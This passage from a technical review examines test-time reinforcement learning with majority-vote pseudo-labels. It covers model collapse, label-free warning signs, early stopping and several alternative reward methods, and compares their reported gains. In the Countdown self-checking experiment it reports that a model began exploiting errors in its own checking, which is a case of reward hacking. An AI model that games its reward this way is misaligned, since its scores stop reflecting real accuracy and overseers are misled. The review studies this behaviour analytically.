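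The choice of model could explain part of the difference. When He and colleagues trained 11 models on DAPO, Qwen3 models were more stable than Qwen2.5 models, and every Llama model eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached full agreement by step 180. But in the re-runs, this model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both gained more than 11 points on an 83-problem version of AMC, so neither collapses on every small test set.

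The benchmark explains more of the collapse. On AIME 2025, the two models started at 0.8% and 0.3%, or about eight and three correct answers out of 960, so there were almost no correct answers for the vote to select. As the Qwen model's vote share rose, its few correct answers disappeared. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a small set doesn't guarantee a good result.

The training budget was also large, at 240 passes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same two models made 240 passes through AIME 2024 and finished slightly or clearly above their starting scores. The software settings may have added to the risk. Haoyu Wang and colleagues list a mini-batch size of 4 for batches of 24 AIME problems. If the mini-batch size counts problems, each batch produced six updates, and settings of this kind made collapse happen earlier in the DAPO experiments.

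Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. He et al. ran adaptation on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, and called the run stable because accuracy on other benchmarks improved. Haoyu Wang et al. scored models on the same questions the models had adapted to, and by that standard the run would have been a failure.

The MMLU-Pro collapse is more worrying than the ones on AIME 2025 because Llama started at 43.5% and had much more accuracy to lose. MMLU-Pro was also the largest test set, with 1,351 questions and about 3,400 steps, and a model can answer every question with the same option letter. The run doesn't show which of these factors mattered most.

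### Warning signs without labels

An operator without gold labels can still monitor the model's outputs. Four measurements are easy to collect, but none reliably separates good runs from bad ones.

| Measurement | Change seen during collapse | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | a sudden jump, or a steady rise towards 100% | successful runs also end with high agreement |
| Token entropy | a fast fall in some runs, very high values in others | either direction can be a bad sign |
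| Response length | very short answers or long repetition | a normal solution with a meaningless final answer |
| KL divergence | a sharp rise | wrong answers that need only a small change |

Agreement is hard to interpret because the training is designed to raise it. On the easy third of DAPO, the reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and accuracy held up. On the full dataset, a sudden rise in reward coincided with a collapse in accuracy. A jump late in training is more suspicious than a high value, but in the AIME 2025 collapse the reward rose steadily, with no obvious jump.

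Entropy moved in opposite directions in two studies. He and colleagues found that voting lowered entropy faster than training with gold labels did. Shafayat and colleagues found very high entropy after the DAPO collapse, because the text before the boxed 1 was nearly random. An alarm triggered only by low entropy would not have detected this collapse.

Response length is also an unreliable sign of collapse. Shorter answers can be an improvement, as they were when TTRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to finish easy problems sooner. The science responses that ended in 0 still contained plausible reasoning, and their length might not have looked unusual.

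KL divergence gave the clearest signal in the DAPO run, but an average over tokens can hide an important change. Suppose a model's token probabilities stay the same throughout a 300-token solution, except that the probability of the final answer token rises from 0.001 to nearly 1. The divergence on that token is about 6.9, but the average over the response is only 0.023. This is less than half of the 0.057 that He and colleagues measured in a stable run, assuming their figure is also a per-token average. Divergence also doesn't show which abilities have changed. The changes could include a loss of safety training, but none of these four studies measured whether the models still refused harmful requests, and none trained on code.

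Another simple check is to compare pseudo-labels across questions. If 20 of 30 AIME problems suddenly have the same pseudo-label, something has almost certainly gone wrong. The check would catch a model that always answers 0 or 1, possibly before it reaches full agreement, but not one that settles on a different wrong answer to each problem.

### Why early stopping usually needs labels

If accuracy rises before it falls, the operator could stop at the peak. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the gold labels to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on the different competitions, so any of these sets would have worked for choosing when to stop.

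This is a modest number of labels, but more than the school has for its 30 new problems. The school could instead use old competition problems with known answers. This works only if accuracy peaks at about the same time on the old and new problems, which is plausible for two mathematics competitions but much less certain when the subject changes. For example, a model's accuracy on labelled textbook questions might not fall while it learns an outdated tax rate from new invoices.

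The operator needs labels to find the accuracy peak directly. Without them, the operator has to stop after a fixed number of steps or when a warning sign appears. A fixed number is hard to choose because the point of collapse depends on the settings. In experiments by He and colleagues, the same model on the same dataset collapsed after anywhere from 20 to 1,000 steps. Warning signs such as the jump in KL divergence on DAPO can appear when accuracy is already falling, so the operator would need to keep earlier checkpoints and guess how far back to go.

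### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues also propose using the timing of collapse to choose which model to train with gold labels, since a full training run for every candidate is expensive. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training with majority votes. A later step is supposed to indicate a better starting model.

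A model crosses the 1% threshold very late in its collapse. When a pseudo-label is right, all the rewards on that question are right, so with 32 questions per step, a single correct pseudo-label would keep reward accuracy above 3%. Reward accuracy falls below 1% only if the pseudo-label is wrong on every question and the model gives that wrong answer in nearly every attempt. The threshold therefore shows how long a model takes to fail completely, and would come too late as a signal to stop.

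For seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, He and colleagues compared the collapse step with the gain on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with gold labels. Models that collapsed later gained more, and the researchers describe the correlation as strong. The collapse step predicted the gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and its chance in one attempt.

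To save computation, they also used settings that make models collapse sooner. The seven models then collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, and their ranking stayed roughly the same. These tests generated an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with gold labels.

The steps fall into two groups, one below 25 and one above 110. With only seven models, a strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between the groups, so it is weaker evidence that the measure can rank similar models. He and colleagues trained and tested on competition mathematics, so the measure may not predict gains in other subjects.

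They also say the measure needs no gold labels, but calculating reward accuracy requires them. An operator could instead record when agreement reaches 99%, but a model that had learned the right answers would also reach that threshold.

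## Changing the reward or adding an outside check

Most proposals for improving on the majority vote still calculate the reward from the same model's outputs. They may recover a correct answer that lost the vote, or make a smaller update when the vote was close. A few methods use outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer. Outside evidence matters most when the model's majority answer would stay wrong no matter how many samples were drawn.

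### Using more of the answer distribution

A majority vote ignores how many votes the runner-up received and how certain the model was in each response. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called DARE that uses both. If $n(a)$ responses give the answer $a$ and their average token entropy is $u(a)$, the answer's weight is

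$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{n(a)/u(a)}{\sum_b n(b)/u(b)}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every response earns the weight of its answer as a reward.

The earlier group of eight answers had four 12s, two 7s, a 9 and a 31. Suppose the two 7s have an average entropy of 0.2 and the other answers 0.5. Then 7 gets a weight of 0.45, 12 gets 0.36, and 9 and 31 get 0.09 each. After GRPO's normalisation, each 7 has an advantage of +1.00 and each 12 has +0.33, so training favours 7 even though 12 has twice as many votes. If the entropies were all equal, the weights would be plain vote shares, as in EMPO.

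DARE also adds a bonus, proportional to $(1 - n(a)/M)(1 - u(a))$ for $M$ responses, that raises the reward for rare answers the model gave with confidence. It removes answers whose weight falls below a threshold so that stray answers don't get the bonus.

This helps only if certainty is a sign of correctness. If the true answer in the example is 12, DARE favours a wrong answer that the plain vote would have rejected. Du and colleagues also prove that a majority-vote reward can't contain more information about correctness than the response itself. The same inequality holds for any reward calculated from the responses, including DARE's, so the proof doesn't show that DARE is better.

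The paper's headline 25.3% relative improvement on AIME 2024 is a rise from 15.8% with TTRL to 19.8% with DARE for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, or about one more problem out of 30. Averaged over five benchmarks, DARE beat TTRL by 2.6 points with this model and by 2.0 with Qwen3-1.7B. Without the bonus and the threshold, the new reward beat TTRL by only 0.7 to 0.9 points on AIME 2024 and AMC, so using the whole distribution seems to add little by itself.

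*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the vote but weights it by confidence. Its method, SCOPE, splits each response into steps at the blank lines. It scores each token with a version of self-certainty computed over only the most probable candidate tokens, averages the scores within each step, then averages over the steps. A short, low-confidence step therefore counts as much as a long, routine one. If a 10-token step scores 2 and a 90-token step scores 6, the average over tokens is 5.6 but the average over steps is 4.

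SCOPE also samples subgroups, with replacement, from all the responses to a question and gives each subgroup a pseudo-label by weighted vote. When one answer is far ahead, every subgroup gets the same label and the rewards match those of a single weighted vote. When two answers are close, each wins in some subgroups, so both earn some reward. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size by balancing agreement within subgroups against the variety of their labels.

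With Qwen3-8B, SCOPE scored 5.6 points above TTRL on AIME 2024, 3.6 on AIME 2025, 5.5 on AMC and 1.3 on MATH-500. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 4.8 points higher than TTRL on AIME 2024 but 1.3 lower on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's score rose from 0.96% to 1.44%, which the paper lists as a 50% improvement.

The subgroups seem to matter more than the confidence scores. With weighted votes but no subgroups, SCOPE beat TTRL on AIME 2024 by only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B. With subgroups and plain votes, the smaller model gained 3.9 points and the larger one 0.6. Weiqin Wang and colleagues also used AIME scores to compare settings for the trade-off, so an operator without gold labels couldn't tune the method this way.

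### Smaller updates when the vote is unstable

If voting over a second sample of responses might give a different answer, it makes sense to learn less from the first. PC-Dr.DPO, which Haoyu Wang and colleagues tested in the 2026 re-runs, does this with Direct Preference Optimization. It trains on pairs of responses in which the preferred one matches the pseudo-label and the other doesn't.

For pair $i$, let $\nu_i$ measure how far the current update has already moved the model towards the preferred response. It is 0.5 if nothing has changed and higher if the preferred response has gained on the other. PC-Dr.DPO weights the pairs from one question by

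$$w_i = \frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta_x}}, \qquad \beta_x = 2\kappa(x)$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the vote share. A low vote share makes the temperature $\beta_x$ small, which shifts weight towards pairs the model already orders as the label suggests. Those pairs have smaller gradients, so an uncertain vote changes the model less.

The effect can be slight. Suppose a question has two pairs with $\nu$ of 0.6 and 0.4. When the vote share is 90%, their weights are 0.56 and 0.44. When it is 25%, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the upper limit on the update size is about 6% lower. At the first gradient step after sampling, the model hasn't changed yet, so every $\nu$ is 0.5 and the temperature has no effect.

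When Haoyu Wang and colleagues gave every question the same temperature, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. Variation between runs may explain part of the AMC drop.

PC-Dr.DPO also caches the responses to a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote favors a different answer, the method ignores that vote and trains the model to reproduce the cached responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 58.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with the cache and 56.3% without it. The method caches unanimous answers whether or not they are correct, so it would also keep training the model on an early mistake after a later vote had corrected it.

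The method also changes how it chooses the label. From the second update on, it adds up how much more probable the responses giving each answer became in the previous update, and uses the answer with the highest total. Going back to counting votes lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on AMC and 1.9 on MATH-500.

The paper's main result is that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Those 24 include 18 wins, 4 ties and 2 cases in which every method collapsed. Where PC-Dr.DPO and TTRL both finished, PC-Dr.DPO's median lead was only 0.8 points.

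Its clearest benefit was preventing large losses on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct finished at 45.3%, compared with 10.9% after TTRL, and the 3-billion-parameter model finished at 64.7% instead of 46.0%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which collapsed under TTRL, reached 45.8%. The ablations don't cover this benchmark, so it isn't clear whether the temperature, the cache, or the switch from GRPO to preference pairs prevented the losses.

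### Asking the same model in another way

When a model is confidently wrong, rephrasing the question might expose the mistake. Co-rewarding, a 2025 method by Zizhuo Zhang and colleagues, compares the model's answers to the original question with its answers to a rephrased version. In He and colleagues' formula for it, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. If the majority answer is 12 for both, GRPO's normalisation makes the result the same as under TTRL. If it is 12 for one and 7 for the other, a response giving either answer earns one point.

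*Self-Harmony* (2025) also rewords questions, but it selects the pseudo-label with a harmonic mean, which penalises an answer that does well on only one wording. Suppose the answer 12 gets 60% of the votes on the original question and 10% on the rewording, while 7 gets 30% and 35%. The answer 12 has the higher ordinary average, 35% to 32.5%, but 7 is selected because it has the higher harmonic mean, 32% to 17%.

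*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains on the reworded questions. After a first vote on a question, the model writes several variants of it if the vote share was between 12.5% and 87.5%. Training then alternates between taking a separate vote on the responses to each variant and taking a single vote on the pooled responses to all of them.

With Qwen3-4B, TTVS scored 90.3% on MATH-500 and 71.1% on AMC, compared with 85.0% and 61.4% for TTRL. Training on the variants separately was enough to beat TTRL by 3.4 points on MATH-500 and 8.4 on AMC, while the pooled vote alone beat it by 1.4 and 1.2. The extra training on reworded questions therefore seems to have helped more than checking for consistency between them. It also takes more sampling, since each variant needs its own 32 responses.

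The variants aren't an independent check either, because the prompt for writing them includes the majority answer. If the true answer is 7 but the majority answer is 12, the model has to write a variant with the answer 12. It may change the problem to fit, and the variant would then confirm the wrong answer. Leaving the answer out of the prompt would avoid this, although the model could still misread both versions in the same way.

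The model can also review its own answers instead of rewording the question. Wu, Tan and colleagues presented one such method, SR-TTRL, at ICML 2026 in another paper titled *Beyond Majority Voting*. SR-TTRL takes one response for each distinct final answer and summarises its reasoning. The model then compares the summaries and uses the answer from the most plausible one as the pseudo-label, so an answer with one vote can beat an answer with forty. On AIME 2024, SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.1% to 55.8%, which is 9.1 points above TTRL.

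A review like this can catch a slip in one solution that another solution avoids. It's less likely to catch a misconception, since the reviewer has the same weights as the model that made the mistake. In the earlier sales tax example, a model that still takes the rate to be 20% would probably choose the invoice that uses 20%, however the question is worded.

### Distilling one set of answers and penalising the other

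*TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats responses differently depending on whether they match the pseudo-label. When Qwen3-1.7B adapted to the AIME 2026 problems, about 85% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. But on the questions with wrong labels, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with the label were also wrong. Penalizing a response for disagreeing is therefore usually correct, another example of the "Lucky Hit" effect.

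TTPO applies GRPO's negative advantages to the disagreeing responses and uses distillation for the agreeing ones. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Here, both are versions of the same model. The teacher has the original weights, reasons at length before answering (Qwen3's "thinking mode") and has the pseudo-label in its prompt. The student answers without thinking mode or the pseudo-label.

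The method also gives more distillation weight to tokens where the student is uncertain or differs from the teacher. It applies the penalty only to the half of the tokens that look most like confident errors, where the model was fairly certain about the next token but chose an improbable one.

Averaged over three competitions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.0% before adaptation, 40.2% with TTRL and 45.2% with TTPO. TTPO also scored 2.3 points higher than TTRL on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Aozhe Wang and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, which an operator couldn't identify without gold labels.

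The pseudo-label accounts for little of the gain. In a version that trained on a separate set of problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.5% on AIME 2026 when the teacher was given the pseudo-label and 45.8% when it wasn't, up from 37.8% before training. Most of the gain therefore came from teaching the model to reason without thinking mode the way it does in thinking mode. This improvement carried over to thinking mode, which the evaluation used. The approach requires a model with both modes.

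The 79% is also weaker support for the penalty than it appears, because a wrong label penalises every correct response. The penalties still seemed to help. On AIME 2026, distilling only the agreeing responses gave 46.7%, and also penalising the others raised this to 48.9%.

### The gains side by side

The table gives scores in per cent. The last column is the difference from TTRL in percentage points.

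| Method | Model | Benchmark | Before | TTRL | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 19.8 | +4.0 |
| | | MATH-500 | 32.7 | 73.0 | 73.6 | +0.6 |
| SCOPE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 16.5 | 22.5 | +6.0 |
| | | MATH-500 | 32.2 | 72.6 | 76.9 | +4.3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 23.5 | +4.4 |
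| | | MATH-500 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 78.2 | +0.3 |
| Co-rewarding, in the 2026 re-runs | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 17.9 | −1.2 |
| | | MATH-500 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 76.9 | −1.0 |
| TTVS | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 36.7 | +10.0 |
| | | MATH-500 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 | +5.3 |
| SR-TTRL | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 29.1 | 46.7 | 55.8 | +9.1 |
| TTPO | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2026 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 48.9 | +9.7 |

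On AIME, the largest difference is only three problems. On AIME 2024, TTVS didn't improve on TTRL for three of the eight models tested.

The rows also can't be used to rank the methods, because TTRL's results vary so much between papers. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B starts at about 11.5% in both the DARE and SCOPE experiments, but TTRL raises it to 24.0% in DARE's and 19.4% in SCOPE's. DARE and SCOPE each add 2.3 points to their own TTRL baseline, half the difference between the baselines. SCOPE's final score of 21.7% is lower than plain TTRL's score in the DARE experiments.

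Some baselines in the TTVS paper may not be new runs. Its four TTRL scores for Llama-3.1-8B exactly match the ones Zuo and colleagues published. The original TTRL method voted over 64 responses, whereas TTVS used 32, so this comparison might not isolate the effect of the variants.

In these papers, Co-rewarding is the only new method tested by anyone other than its developers. In the experiments by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, it scored below TTRL in 23 of 30 cases and above it in 2. In the SCOPE paper, it beat TTRL on AMC with both Qwen3 models but scored only 28.4% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 47.1% for TTRL. Du and colleagues found it slightly worse than TTRL on most benchmarks. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these tests may understate what Co-rewarding can do. Other researchers have not yet tested the advantages of DARE, SCOPE, PC-Dr.DPO,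 TTVS, SR-TTRL and TTPO.

### What counts as outside information

He et al. divide rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's own outputs or probabilities, and external ones, which come from data or computation outside the model. When the model's outputs are the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong, only an external reward can distinguish the two cases. All the methods in the table use intrinsic rewards. These can still help when the model's responses contain signs of the right answer that a simple vote ignores.

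Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding a formula for an integral can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points. Similarly, a test suite can check code, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof. These checks don't become less reliable as the model changes, and a model can't pass them just by giving the same answer repeatedly. The school with 30 competition problems could use them for some questions, for example by substituting a proposed number back into an equation.

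He and colleagues studied the idea with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 25 and a target of 50, one solution is 25 × (5 − 3). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to judge whether the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target. The model's answer, true or false, was the training reward.

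In the main experiment, the model judged its own expressions. A program also checked them, but only to measure accuracy and to supply the reward in a comparison run. He and colleagues present the model's judgment as an example of an external reward, but it's self-generated by the definition used for the other methods. The main experiment therefore tests whether a model can check answers better than it can find them, and doesn't show what an outside check would add.

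Both models became more accurate with this reward than with a certainty reward, average log-probability. Around step 200, the model started to exploit errors in its own checking, and reward accuracy dropped. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% and rose to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base model succeeded with only one.

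Countdown is an unusually favourable case for self-checking because the puzzle contains everything needed to check a solution, and the check takes only a few steps of arithmetic. Checking a competition answer can require solving most of the problem again. The experiment also didn't compare self-checking with majority voting, and it trained and tested on separate puzzles, so it wasn't test-time adaptation.

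*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds an outside check to the vote by using evidence such as the result of running code to decide which responses should count for more. This can catch arithmetic errors that many responses share. But if the model sets up the wrong equation or uses last year's tax rate for an invoice, the code will carry out that calculation correctly and the error will remain. Catching those errors takes an independent check of the equation or a current source for the rate. The judge that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained on labelled photographs uses a different kind of outside information, the labels that people gave to similar examples.

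*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) also updates a model on the problem it's trying to solve, but on tasks such as writing faster code, where a program can score the whole result of each attempt. The model can then learn from a single unusually good attempt, even if all its other attempts produce the same worse solution.
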